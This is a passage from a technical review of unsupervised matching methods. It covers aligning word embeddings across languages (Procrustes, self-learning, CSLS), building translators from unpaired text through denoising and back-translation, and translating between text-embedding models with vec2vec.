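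Better vectors gave much more accurate matches. For rarer English words, the right Spanish word was among the five nearest about 60% of the time with vectors trained on billions of words of news, but only 25% of the time with vectors trained on the smaller collections.

### The Procrustes formula

Later researchers got better results by requiring the map to be orthogonal, which also gives an exact formula for the best map. Write the source vectors as the columns of a matrix X and their translations, in the same order, as the columns of Y. We want the orthogonal W that minimises

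‖WX − Y‖² = ‖WX‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WᵀYXᵀ)

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. An orthogonal W preserves lengths, so the first two terms are fixed and we only need to maximize the trace.

1. Compute the singular value decomposition YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, with entries σᵢ that are never negative.
2. Substitute this into the trace. Matrices can move from one end of a product to the other without changing its trace, so it equals tr(QΣ), or the sum of Qᵢᵢσᵢ, where Q = VᵀWᵀU.
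3. Q is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The trace is therefore largest when Q is the identity matrix.
4. Solve VᵀWᵀU = I for W, which gives W = UVᵀ.

In the invented spaces from earlier, *dog* at (1, 0) corresponds to *perro* at (0, 1), and *bread* at (0, 1) corresponds to *pan* at (−1, 0). With these two anchors, YXᵀ has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). This matrix is orthogonal, so we can take it as U and let Σ and V be the identity. W is then the same matrix, which rotates the space by a quarter turn. It sends *cat* from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8), which is where *gato* is.

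If the vector for *perro* were twice as long, at (0, 2), the second row of YXᵀ would be (2, 0) and the singular values would be 2 and 1. The formula leaves out Σ, so W would still be a quarter turn.

Two independent anchors determine W completely in two dimensions, but 300 dimensions require 300. With only 25 anchors, the rotation of the other 275 dimensions is undetermined. A small dictionary therefore has to grow before the map is useful.

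### The self-learning loop

The refinement loop expands the dictionary by using its own translations as new anchors. In each round, it fits W to the current pairs with the Procrustes formula, maps the source words with W, and takes the mutual nearest neighbours (words that are each other's nearest) as the next pairs.

Conneau and colleagues take anchors only from the most frequent words, because rare words have less reliable vectors. Their adversarial start was good enough that rounds after the first usually added less than one percentage point. The loop helps more when it starts with very few known pairs. An earlier version by Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre reached 37.3% accuracy from English to Italian with 25 known pairs, compared with 39.7% with 5,000.

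That earlier version usually searched only from the source language to the target. A one-way search can pair the same target word with many source words, and these repeats may keep the map poorly aligned. Artetxe and colleagues later searched in both directions and kept every pair they found. Searching in only one direction lowered their average accuracy for English to Italian from 48.1% to 45.4%.

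The loop can also settle on a wrong answer. For example, four English words might lie on a circle at 0°, 90°, 180° and 280°, with their Spanish translations at the same angles. The right map leaves every word where it is. If the first match gives a half turn instead, the English words land at 180°, 270°, 0° and 100°, each within 10° of a Spanish word that isn't its translation. All four pairs are mutual nearest neighbours, and the best map for them is the same half turn, so the loop stops there. The average cosine of these wrong pairs is 0.992, compared with 1 for the right ones.

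Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, tested adversarial matching on similarly misleading artificial data, which had two large clusters with smaller clusters inside them. The method always aligned the large clusters, but in half the runs it put the smaller ones in the wrong places. They found similar mistakes with real words. An unsupervised method translated *aunt* into Russian as "grandmother", *Uruguay* as "Argentina" and *comedian* as "actor".

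### Hubs and how to correct for them

Nearest neighbours are also unreliable because spaces with many dimensions often contain hubs, which are points that are near neighbours of very many others. A hub in the target language can become the translation of dozens of unrelated words, while other words are not the nearest neighbour of any word.

Conneau and colleagues correct for this with cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which lowers the scores of words that are close to everything:

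CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r_T(Wx) − r_S(y)

Here r_T(Wx) is the average cosine between the mapped source word and its K nearest target words, and r_S(y) is the average cosine between the target word and its K nearest mapped source words. The paper uses K = 10 and reports essentially the same results with 5 and 50.

Suppose a mapped word has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with a hub and 0.66 with its correct translation. Plain nearest-neighbour search picks the hub. But the hub's average cosine with its own neighbours is 0.65, while the correct translation's is only 0.40.

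| Candidate | Cosine | r_S | 2 × cosine − r_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Right word | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The right word now ranks first. The remaining term, r_T(Wx), is the same for both candidates, so it can't change their order. It matters when we search from the target language back to the source, because the candidates are then different source words.

For a map fitted to a dictionary, CSLS raised precision from 77.4% to 81.4% for English to Spanish and from 22.1% to 29.3% for English to Esperanto. It matters far more inside the self-learning loop. When Artetxe and colleagues removed CSLS from their system and kept everything else, average accuracy fell to 0% for all four language pairs. The loop fits each new map to the previous map's matches, so a wrong match caused by a hub affects the next map as well as the word being looked up.

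Patra and colleagues also exclude any target word that is the nearest neighbour of too many source words, which improved results slightly further. Neither correction would help with the half turn, because no word there is a hub.

### Scoring a match without a dictionary

Someone with no known pairs still has to decide when to stop the loop, which settings to use and whether to trust the result. As a guide, Conneau and colleagues translate the 10,000 most frequent source words with CSLS and take the average cosine between each word and its supposed translation. In their experiments, this average tracked true accuracy better than the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of vectors did.

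*Duality Regularization for Unsupervised Bilingual Lexicon Induction* (2019), however, reports that the score doesn't always work well in adversarial training, and averages it with the score for the opposite direction. *Unsupervised Word Translation Pairing using Refinement based Point Set Registration* (2020) also found that a two-way score tracked accuracy better. This is probably because a one-way score can stay high when the mapped words crowd into only part of the target space.

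The criterion used to select a model can matter as much as the method. In *Constrained Density Matching and Modeling for Cross-lingual Alignment of Contextualized Representations* (2022), models selected with a good criterion did much better than the same models trained for a fixed five passes through the data.

A wrong match can still have a high average cosine, as the half turn's 0.992 shows. Refinement also raises this average, so a rise during refinement is weak evidence of success. No fixed value counts as good. Artetxe and colleagues measured average cosines for a random map and for the best map, but they used dictionary pairs, so someone without a dictionary can't make the same comparison.

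### Restarts, round trips and shuffled data

Without an answer key, a run can be judged partly by comparing it with other runs of the same solver. Hoshen and Wolf ran theirs 500 times each for English–French and English–Arabic, and measured how far each word was from its nearest mapped counterpart, in both directions. Runs with a distance well below the median were almost always good. This rule works only when a minority of runs succeed, because no run stands out if they all fail or all succeed. They also warn that many wrong maps can score well if the vectors are spread equally in every direction.

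Checking whether runs agree is a different test, and the majority of runs can be wrong. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) found that the adversarial method failed from English to Estonian, Finnish and Greek, although about one run in ten did roughly as well as the method did for Turkish, where it reached 32.7%. In Patra and colleagues' artificial data, half the runs would agree on the wrong map.

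A round trip translates a word into the other language and back. For an orthogonal map, the way back is Wᵀ, and WᵀWx = x for every x, so even a random rotation returns each vector to its starting point. The test is informative only if we replace the mapped vector with its nearest target word before going back. This catches many hubs and words without a counterpart, but all four words in the half-turn example still pass. The test is stricter for two separately learned maps, unless their training already rewarded consistent round trips.

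Comparing the solver's score with its scores on shuffled data tests whether it would report a good score for any input. Gröger and colleagues calibrated their similarity measures by shuffling which items went together, but that does nothing here because an unsupervised solver ignores the order of the items. We could instead shuffle each coordinate separately across all the words in one space, which preserves the values of every coordinate but destroys the relations between words. We would then have to rerun the whole procedure on the shuffled vectors, including restarts and the selection of the best run.

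A score well above the shuffled ones is evidence that the spaces share some structure, but the individual pairs could still be wrong. Matching every animal to the wrong animal, for example, would also score higher than shuffled data.

An error caused by symmetry passes all of these tests. If we move the fourth English word and its translation from 280° to 270°, the half turn fits perfectly, with an average cosine of 1. Every word returns to itself after the round trip, and the score exceeds the score on shuffled data by as much as the right map's does. Different runs can also agree on the wrong map. Only information from outside the two spaces can reveal the mistake, and here one trusted pair would be enough.

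### A few pairs kept back

Even 20 known pairs that the solver never sees are therefore a better check than any of the indirect tests. With 1,000 candidates per word, random guessing would get two or more of the 20 right only about once in 5,000 attempts. But a solver that always finds the right group of 20 similar words and guesses within it would get at least two right about 26% of the time. The test should therefore include words that are easily confused with others, such as *aunt* and *grandmother*, and require more than two correct answers to pass.

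Such pairs are usually available. Artetxe, Ruder and colleagues (2020), in *A Call for More Rigor in Unsupervised Cross-lingual Learning*, note that the PanLex project has at least 20 words for 6,854 language varieties. They argue that having plenty of text but no translations is unrealistic for human languages, though it may be realistic for an unknown or non-human one.

### Hidden supervision

Many systems described as unsupervised have used some information about which items correspond. Artetxe, Ruder and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, the two languages' symbols should count as entirely separate, so any link through a shared writing system is an additional signal. Researchers working on word vectors usually treat identically spelled words as weak supervision, and Søgaard and colleagues call their own method supervised when it starts from such words. Machine translation researchers,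 however, have often used these words in systems they call unsupervised.

Shared numerals can be enough to start the earlier self-learning method. Artetxe and colleagues report that it reached 39.4% from English to Italian when it started from numerals, almost the same as with 5,000 dictionary pairs. But when Conneau and colleagues tried it on vectors trained on text without digits, it failed for every language pair.

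A shared vocabulary is harder to spot. Some systems split words in both languages into pieces from a single list. A name, web address or number that appears in both languages then has the same representation on both sides before alignment begins.

Word frequency is a milder case. Many solvers start with only the most frequent words in each language, which assumes that common words tend to have common translations. Frequencies come from each language's own text, so they aren't paired data, but they are information beyond the geometry. Two models trained on very different subjects might not have comparable frequencies.

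The training algorithm can matter just as much. Søgaard and colleagues reached 81.9% accuracy translating words from English to Spanish when the same algorithm had produced both sets of vectors. When they used a different word2vec-style algorithm for Spanish, accuracy fell to 0%, although the new Spanish vectors did well on Spanish-only tests.

The answer key can also influence a result through the choice of settings. Artetxe and colleagues tested an older adversarial method on Turkish and English. It averaged 18% with one value of a setting and 0% with another, but the second value worked better for Spanish and Italian. Hoshen and Wolf found that centring the vectors was crucial for the adversarial method in nearly all non-European languages but made results worse for European ones. They stated that they reported whichever result was better. This favoured the rival method, but someone without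 an answer key couldn't have made that choice.

Choosing the best run has the same effect, as it did for the adversarial method's Italian results. But selection doesn't always weaken a conclusion. Vulić and colleagues gave the unsupervised method its best configuration for each language pair, and it still did worse every time than a method that used 500 known word pairs.

Artetxe, Ruder and colleagues suspect that much of the work on word vectors used the test set to guide development, because the standard dictionaries had no separate validation set. They note that even Conneau and colleagues needed parallel data to develop their unsupervised score. They don't think anyone can develop a method without any parallel data, so they recommend developing on one language pair and testing on others.

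### A checklist for success "without paired data"

1. List everything the solver received, including word frequencies and spellings as well as the vectors.
2. Check for shared symbols. If possible, replace the words on each side with unrelated codes before training the embeddings, and see whether the result survives.
3. Find out who chose the settings and the stopping point, and what data they used. Any known pairs used for this should come from a different pair of spaces.
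4. Ask for the results of every run, and for the rule that selected the final one. That rule shouldn't depend on the answer key.
5. Check how many items the score leaves out. Mikolov and colleagues' precision at 1 rose from 53% to 78% when their method skipped uncertain words, but it then translated only 17% of the test words.
6. Compare the result with the same procedure on shuffled data.
7. Look for rival matches. Start the solver from half turns, reflections and swaps of similar groups, and see whether any of them score nearly as well.
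8. Retrain the embeddings and repeat the match. If the claim is meant to be general, also change the texts and the training algorithm.
9. Test on known pairs that played no part in development, including items with close rivals.
10. Compare the result with a method that uses a few anchors. According to *A survey of neural-network-based methods utilising comparable data for finding translation equivalents* (2024), unsupervised methods still trail supervised ones, and even a small starting dictionary can help significantly.

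## Building a translator from unpaired text

A dictionary found by matching two embedding spaces can translate a sentence word by word, but the result is usually poor because languages order their words differently and many expressions have no word-for-word equivalent. In late 2017, two groups turned such dictionaries into sentence translators using only a separate body of text in each language. Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2017) described one in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, and Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) described the other in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*. Earlier researchers had treated foreign text as a cipher to crack, but their methods worked only in limited settings such as short sentences.

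### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU, the 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, has this formula:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the translation's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, counting each sequence at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. B penalises short translations. It is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference's length and c is the translation's.

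Lample and colleagues show how their system's translation of one French photo caption changed during training. The French caption is *un homme est debout près d'une série de jeux vidéo dans un bar*, and the reference translation is "a man is standing by a group of video games in a bar". The last column gives the formula's result for each version, counting the full stop as a word.

| Round | Translation | BLEU |
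|---|---|---|
| 0 (word by word) | a man is seated near a series of games video in a bar | 29 |
| 1 | a man is standing near a closeup of other games in a bar | 47 |
| 2 | a man is standing near a bunch of video video game in a bar | 37 |
| 3 | a man is standing near a bunch of video games in a bar | 63 |

The last version is a good translation but loses 37 points for using "near a bunch" instead of "by a group". BLEU is more useful over a whole test set, where such differences in wording matter less. Scores from different languages or test sets aren't comparable. Scores also depend on the scoring script. One system's English-to-French output gets 36.2 with one script and 33.6 with another.

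### A rough start, denoising and back-translation

*Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, by Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018), calls learning to translate from unpaired text ill-posed, because there are many ways to pair the sentences of two languages. It identifies three things that make the task workable: a sensible starting point, a model of how sentences in each language should read, and repeated back-translation.

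The 2017 systems started from matched word vectors. Each had an encoder, which turns a sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which writes a sentence from them. The encoder was the same for both languages, and because the word vectors were matched, a French word and its English translation entered it as similar vectors.

The system learns what well-formed sentences look like by denoising. Lample and colleagues deleted each word with probability 0.1, shuffled the rest so that no word moved more than about three places, and trained the system to restore the original. If C(x) is the corrupted version of sentence x, the loss is the average of −log P(x | C(x)). Without the corruption, the system could copy its input word by word and learn nothing about the language.

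In principle, the system could then encode a French sentence and decode it into English. But denoising never requires it to go from one language to the other. When Artetxe and colleagues trained with denoising alone, French-to-English translation scored 7.3, worse than the 10.0 for word-by-word translation.

Back-translation adds that practice. The system translates a real sentence into the other language, then trains in reverse, with its own translation as the input and the real sentence as the target. For source sentences x and target sentences y, the loss is

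L = E[−log P(y | u(y))] + E[−log P(x | v(x))]

E means the average over the available text, u(y) is the system's translation of y into the source language, and v(x) is its translation of x into the target language. Each training step treats these translations as fixed.

Either the word vectors or a first batch of word-by-word translations can supply the initial word match. On photo captions, Lample and colleagues got a French-to-English score of 28.1 after one round with both. Dropping either one lowered the score by at most two points, but dropping both lowered it to 9.2.

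### One sentence through a round

The caption about video games goes through the first round like this:

1. The dictionary turns the French caption into "a man is seated near a series of games video in a bar".
2. The system takes this faulty English as input and trains to produce the original French. This improves translation into French.
3. Meanwhile, the dictionary turns real English captions into faulty French. "A boy plays video games" might become *un garçon joue vidéo jeux*. The system trains to recover the English from this, which improves translation into English.
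4. Between these steps, the system restores corrupted sentences in both languages. It learns that "video" goes before "games" in English even when the input has them in another order.
5. The updated system translates the French caption again and produces the version in the second row of the table. The next round uses this translation as its input for step 2.

*Debout* means "standing", so the dictionary's "seated" was wrong. The correction probably came from step 3. If the dictionary translated "standing" correctly as *debout*, many training pairs would have had *debout* in the input and "standing" in the target. Training can correct a mistake in one direction of the dictionary this way, as long as the other direction doesn't make the matching mistake.

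### Why errors shrink

The target in back-translation is always a sentence a person wrote. Mistakes appear only in the input, so the system learns to produce clean text from faulty text. Its translations improve, which provides better inputs for training the opposite direction.

Lample and colleagues measured this with a phrase-based system, an older kind of translator that combines a table of phrase translations with a language model. They filled the first table with 300,000 source phrases and the 200 target phrases nearest to each. French-to-English translation scored 17.5 with this table, 26.2 after one round of back-translation and 27.2 after four. The language model corrected some of the table's mistakes, and the corrected translations produced a better table for the next round.

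Mistakes in the input can still do some harm. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2019), in *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation*, give the example of a synthetic corpus that pairs *dos gatos* with "two cat" 90 times and with "two cats" 10 times. The system would never need to translate "two cat", but it would estimate the probability of "two cats" as a translation of *dos gatos* at 0.1 instead of 1. To fix this, they built synthetic corpora in both directions and kept only the phrase pairs found in both, so every phrase in the phrase table had to occur in real text.

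### When errors reinforce each other

Back-translation rewards a system for recovering the original sentence, even when the translation in between is wrong. If a system translates German *vier* ("four") as "eight" and "eight" as *vier*, it can still recover every sentence perfectly. Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) found such a case in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, where "four maps" became "eight things". The two numbers appear in similar contexts, so the language model doesn't penalize the swap either. The 2017 system from Artetxe and colleagues similarly translated *octobre* as "May". These errors are sentence-level versions of the half turn that passed every internal test on word vectors.

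A system that copies its input instead of translating it also completes the round trip perfectly. Kim and colleagues built a toy task in which one language had only lowercase letters and the other only capitals. A system could bring the loss to zero either by converting each letter to the other case or by copying it unchanged. All ten runs learned to convert when matching letters started with the same vectors, but only two did when they started with different ones. Real systems also left whole stretches of Russian or Chinese untranslated. Removing the signal that identified the input language to the encoder raised one Russian-to-English score from 4.3 to 11.9.

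Lample and colleagues used round-trip BLEU to decide when to stop training, and it had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with true BLEU. For choosing between settings, the correlation was 0.75. But a system that copied everything would score a perfect 100, so round-trip BLEU is a useful guide only when the starting point and the training already make copying unlikely.

More training data can also fail to make up for a poor initialization. Kim and colleagues initialized one German–English system from a language model trained on 10,000 sentences and another from one trained on 20 million. The first never produced reasonable translations, even with 20 million sentences for the translation stage, while the second reached about 20 BLEU with only 100,000.

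### Scores from 2017 to 2021

The first large improvement came from phrase-based systems, which have far fewer parameters than neural networks. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018), in *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation*, built one at about the same time as Lample and colleagues. In 2019, Artetxe and colleagues used an improved phrase-based system to produce the first training data for a neural one, then gradually replaced that data with the neural system's own translations.

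Other groups replaced the dictionary with pretraining, training a whole network on general text before adapting it to translation. In *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, Lample and Conneau (2019) trained one network to fill in hidden words in both languages. It then scored 34.3 translating German to English on a 2016 news test, more than nine points above the previous best. In *MASS*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2019) hid a run of consecutive words and trained the decoder to predict them, which trains the encoder and decoder together.

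Han, Babuschkin and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only*, first asked GPT-3 for translations. They used about a thousand of these in each direction as examples to generate millions more, trained smaller models on the results, and ran 40 rounds of back-translation.

| System | French to English | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Artetxe and colleagues, 2017 | 15.6 | 15.1 |
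| Lample and colleagues, 2017 | 14.3 | 15.1 |
| Artetxe and colleagues, 2018, phrase-based | 25.9 | 26.2 |
| Lample and colleagues, 2018, phrase-based | 27.2 | 28.1 |
| Artetxe and colleagues, 2019, phrase-based then neural | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Song and colleagues, 2019 | – | 37.5 |
| Han and colleagues, 2021 | 37.1 | 42.1 |

These scores are all on English and French news from 2014, although the scoring scripts differ. The best supervised system that Artetxe and colleagues cited in 2019 scored 45.6 from English to French. From English to German, their own system narrowly beat the best supervised entry of 2014.

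English and French are a favourable pair. One pretrained unsupervised system tested by Kim and colleagues scored 23.8 from German to English, against 39.5 for a supervised system. The scores were 12.0 against 29.1 from Russian, 1.5 against 26.2 from Chinese, and 0.6 against 9.9 from Gujarati. For German and English, a system trained on 50,000 sentence pairs and unpaired text beat an unsupervised system that had 100 million sentences in each language.

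Some of the unpaired text was also unusually well matched. Lample and colleagues built their 2017 English–French corpus from a collection of translations, taking the English from one half and the French from the other. No sentence appeared with its translation, but the two languages covered the same subjects and came from the same sources. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* tested how much including the translations helps by training on United Nations documents with and without them. Removing them lowered the French-to-English score only from 27.6 to 27.0, but lowered the Russian-to-English score from 23.7 to 21.2.

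### Programming languages

*Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Rozière, Lachaux and colleagues, 2020) used the same method to translate functions between C++, Java and Python. Its system, TransCoder, combined pretraining, denoising and back-translation on public code.

Researchers can test a translated function by running it and its reference on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. This is a better test than BLEU, which measures word overlap and can give a high score to a program broken by a single wrong symbol. About 61% of TransCoder's first answers passed this test when it translated C++ to Java, though only about 3% were identical to the reference.

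Running the translated code can also catch mistakes that survive a round trip. A translator that swaps 4 and 8 in both directions recovers the original program, but the intermediate program will usually return the wrong result. A follow-up, *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (2021), automatically generated tests for functions and trained only on the translations that passed. The error rate for translating Java to Python and Python to C++ fell by more than 35%.

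The tests supply information from outside the two bodies of text, so the follow-up relies on more than shared structure. The original TransCoder did too, because programming languages share digits, operators, keywords such as *if* and *while*, and English variable names, all of which act as anchors. Many of the natural-language systems had similar help from shared numerals, spellings or word pieces.

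### Translations that nobody meant to include

General language models now translate well on request, often without any training designed for translation. But they can learn from the bilingual pages, phrasebooks, subtitles and language lessons in web text, even if nobody has labeled these as translations. Their ability to translate therefore doesn't show that they learned the correspondence between languages from separate texts.

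*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) examined the bilingual text in the training data of PaLM, a Google language model. It found more than 30 million translation pairs covering at least 44 languages. About 1.4% of the training examples contained more than one language, and 0.34% contained a translated sentence pair. The researchers also trained smaller models with and without the bilingual text. Removing it made translation substantially worse, though less so in the larger of these models.

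*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared how different kinds of bilingual text affect translation. Removing all mixed-language documents, about 2% of the training text, cut BLEU by more than half. Putting back only the documents with translations recovered most of the loss, while putting back those that merely switched between languages helped little. The models' ability to answer questions across languages barely changed, so they may share some structure between languages without being able to use it to translate well.

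The translation ability that remains after such filtering is a rough upper limit on how much structure contributes. The true contribution could be smaller, because filters miss some translations and the languages still share names, numbers and spellings.

These findings change how to interpret the score of 42.1 that Han and colleagues reported. They used no parallel text for the translation task itself, but GPT-3 had been trained on a large body of internet text. Reducing the pool of GPT-3 translations to three in each direction made little difference to the final score. Han and colleagues thought their models had already learned a good deal about French, and that the main difficulty was getting them to express it. Some of that knowledge may have come from accidental translations in the training text.

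### Learning a language from one book

Using a language with almost no text on the internet avoids most of this problem. For *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) chose Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesian Papua. They gave language models passages from a grammar book, a bilingual word list and a small collection of translated sentences. They scored the translations with chrF, which resembles BLEU but compares short sequences of characters.

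The best model scored 44.7 translating from Kalamang to English and 45.8 in the other direction. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

Although the model seemed to have learned the language from an explanation of its rules, almost all of the improvement came from the many Kalamang sentences, with English translations, that illustrate those rules in the book. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* by separating the translated examples from the explanations. They found similar results for Nepali and Guarani, and an ordinary translation model trained on the parallel examples did about as well as a language model with the book.

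The explanations may still help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. But the Kalamang experiments are evidence that language models can learn from very few pairs, which is different from learning without any.

### What structure alone has achieved

The cleanest evidence comes from the older systems, especially where the two languages have different alphabets. Lample and colleagues trained phrase vectors for Russian and English separately, matched them with the adversarial method, and used default settings instead of tuning on known translations. Translation from Russian to English scored 8.1 with the first phrase table and 16.6 after four rounds of back-translation. Shared spelling can explain little of this, though Russian text does contain digits and some names in Latin letters.

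A score of 16.6 means rough translations with many mistakes, but it is about twice what the initial phrase table achieved. Two bodies of text can therefore share enough structure to improve on the initial phrase matches and produce translated sentences.

However, both bodies of text in the Russian experiment were news from the same years. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* also paired Russian United Nations documents with general English web pages, and the score was 0.7.

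## Translating between text-embedding models

A text-embedding model turns a passage into a vector, so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings by comparing vectors. Two models usually give the same passage quite different vectors. Translating between them means predicting the second model's vector for a passage from the first model's, without seeing the passage. This is easy with paired data, but Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did it without paired data in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*.

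### Why whole texts are harder than words

A solver that pairs individual words across two languages has correct pairs to find, because words form a closed list and most common words in one language have a counterpart in the other. Passages don't form such a list, and *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) compares a collection of them to a sparse sample from an infinite vocabulary. Two collections of a million passages may have none in common, in which case every pairing between them is wrong. The solver has to learn a general map from passages that are only similar, and the test is whether the map works on new ones. Frequency doesn't help match passages either, because most occur only once.

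Methods for finding an initial match between word vectors do badly on text-embedding models. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) tried several on two such models and measured the share of wrong candidates that ended up closer to a translated vector than the right one did. This share is 0 for a perfect map and 0.5 for a random one. It was 0.499 for sorted similarity signatures, 0.503 for matching the main axes of the two clouds, and 0.455 and 0.527 for two versions of Gromov-Wasserstein matching. The tests left out refinement, but it would have had almost nothing to build on.

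Matching embeddings is hard even when both models have embedded the same passages. Jha and colleagues tested four standard matching algorithms on this easier task, using 8,192 passages. For models built on different pretrained networks, even the best algorithm matched almost no passages correctly. The right passage ranked between 2,664th and 3,888th on average, compared with about 4,096th by chance.

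### How vec2vec works

Jha and colleagues start from what they call the strong Platonic representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks trained with the same objective and modality, but on different data and with different architectures, become similar enough that one can learn to translate between their representations without paired data.

The vec2vec method assumes that someone has a collection of vectors from an unknown model that they can't run. They can run a second model on any text, and they know roughly what kind of text the vectors encode, such as English prose. If translation works, a leaked database of vectors could reveal information about the original texts.

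The translator consists of small neural networks. An input adapter for each model (A₁ and A₂) carries its vectors into a shared space. A shared backbone, T, processes them there, and an output adapter for each model (B₁ and B₂) carries them back out. Translating from model 1 to model 2 applies A₁, then T, then B₂:

F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁

Finishing with B₁ instead gives R₁ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₁, which should return a vector to where it started. F₂ and R₂ do the same for model 2. Training combines four kinds of loss:

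- The adversarial loss uses discriminators, as in adversarial word mapping. Two of them try to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and two more try to tell which model a vector in the shared space came from. This pushes the clouds of vectors to overlap, but it doesn't ensure that each passage lands in the right place within the cloud.
- The reconstruction loss is the average of |R₁(x) − x|², plus the same for model 2. It keeps the shared space from discarding information about a passage.
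- The cycle-consistency loss is the average of |F₂(F₁(x)) − x|², plus the same in the other direction. It penalises translations that can't be reversed, such as sending many different passages to one point.
- The distance-preservation loss compares the dot product of two passages' vectors before and after translation. If two passages have a dot product of 0.8 in one model, their translations should too.

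The published formula for the last loss takes its two dot products from different batches. This is probably a notation error, because the i-th passages in the two batches are unrelated.

A map that preserved every dot product exactly would act on the vectors as a rotation or reflection. The distance-preservation loss therefore trains a very flexible network towards the kind of map that the Procrustes formula gives directly. As with word vectors, a mistake caused by symmetry does not increase any of the losses.

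### Results on familiar and unfamiliar text

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two disjoint sets of a million text chunks, each 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Both sets came from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. For each translated vector, they then tested whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right one. The main experiments used five models. GTE, E5 and Stella are built on a pretrained network called BERT, while GTR and Granite are built on two others.

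The table gives top-1 accuracy for five of the 20 directions, on new text from Natural Questions and on medical records. "Untranslated" means comparing the two models' vectors as they are.

| From | To | Natural Questions, untranslated | Natural Questions, vec2vec | Medical, untranslated | Medical, vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stella | GTE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTE | E5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
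| Granite | GTR | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| GTE | GTR | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| E5 | GTR | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Vectors from the three BERT models barely need translating, presumably because the models still share much of the orientation they inherited from BERT. The 14 directions between models built on different networks are a harder test, since untranslated vectors score 0.00 there. On Natural Questions, vec2vec scored between 0.82 and 1.00 in these directions, which is high for a method that uses no paired data.

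The highest average cosine similarity between a translation and its target, 0.92, is less impressive because it comes from Stella and GTE, which match perfectly without translation. Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of translation quality here. From Granite to GTE, vec2vec reached 0.87, but a matching algorithm that got almost no passages right reached 0.85. A model's vectors tend to share a large component. Dar puts the average vector at roughly 30–70% of a vector's length, so even an average of many passages looks similar to every passage.

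Accuracy depended heavily on the amount of data. With a million GTR vectors and 10,000 GTE vectors, translation accuracy from GTE to GTR was 0.01. It rose to 0.81 with 50,000 GTE vectors and levelled off at 0.92 with 500,000.

Medical records were much harder to translate. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 14% in nine of the 14 directions, which is still far above chance. The translations were often in the right region of the embedding space. From Granite to GTE, for example, the right record ranked 346th on average, but it came first only 8% of the time.

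Results from the BERT models GTE and E5 suggest that medical records are distinct enough to tell apart. Matching untranslated GTE vectors to E5's vectors identified 98% of the records, but translation reduced this to 54%. The translator, which was trained on Wikipedia text, damaged information that the original vectors contained. Rare terms may also be part of the problem, since *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* finds that text-embedding models' representations are less similar for rarer words.

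Results with CLIP, which learned its text vectors by matching captions to images, were also weak. Accuracy ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 when translating into CLIP's space and from 0.00 to 0.72 when translating out of it. Translation between CLIP and either GTE or E5 scored 0.01 or less in both directions. CLIP differs from the other models in its training objective, data and number of dimensions, so it is unclear which difference lowered accuracy.

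### Choosing the best of several runs

Adversarial training is as unstable here as it was for word vectors. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators from different random starts for a pair of models built on the same network, and another 15 for a pair built on different networks. After ten passes through the data, 14 of the same-network translators had reached 80% accuracy, but only three of the others had.

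The main results therefore use the best of several starts. At a success rate of one in five, ten starts would give an 89% chance of at least one good map. Jha and colleagues don't say how many starts they tried or how they chose the best. If they used the losses, someone without pairs could do the same. If they used accuracy on known pairs, the results show that training can find a good map, but not that someone without pairs could tell which map to keep.

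Removing the distance-preservation loss, the cycle-consistency loss or the discriminators in the shared space reduced GTE-to-GTR accuracy from 0.91 to 0.00. The paper reports no test without the reconstruction loss. These results are limited evidence that every component is necessary, because most runs of the complete method also fell short on the pair of unrelated models, and the paper doesn't say how many starts each reduced version got. Accuracy also fell to 0.00 without hyperparameter tuning, which again raises the question of whether known pairs guided the choice of hyperparameters.

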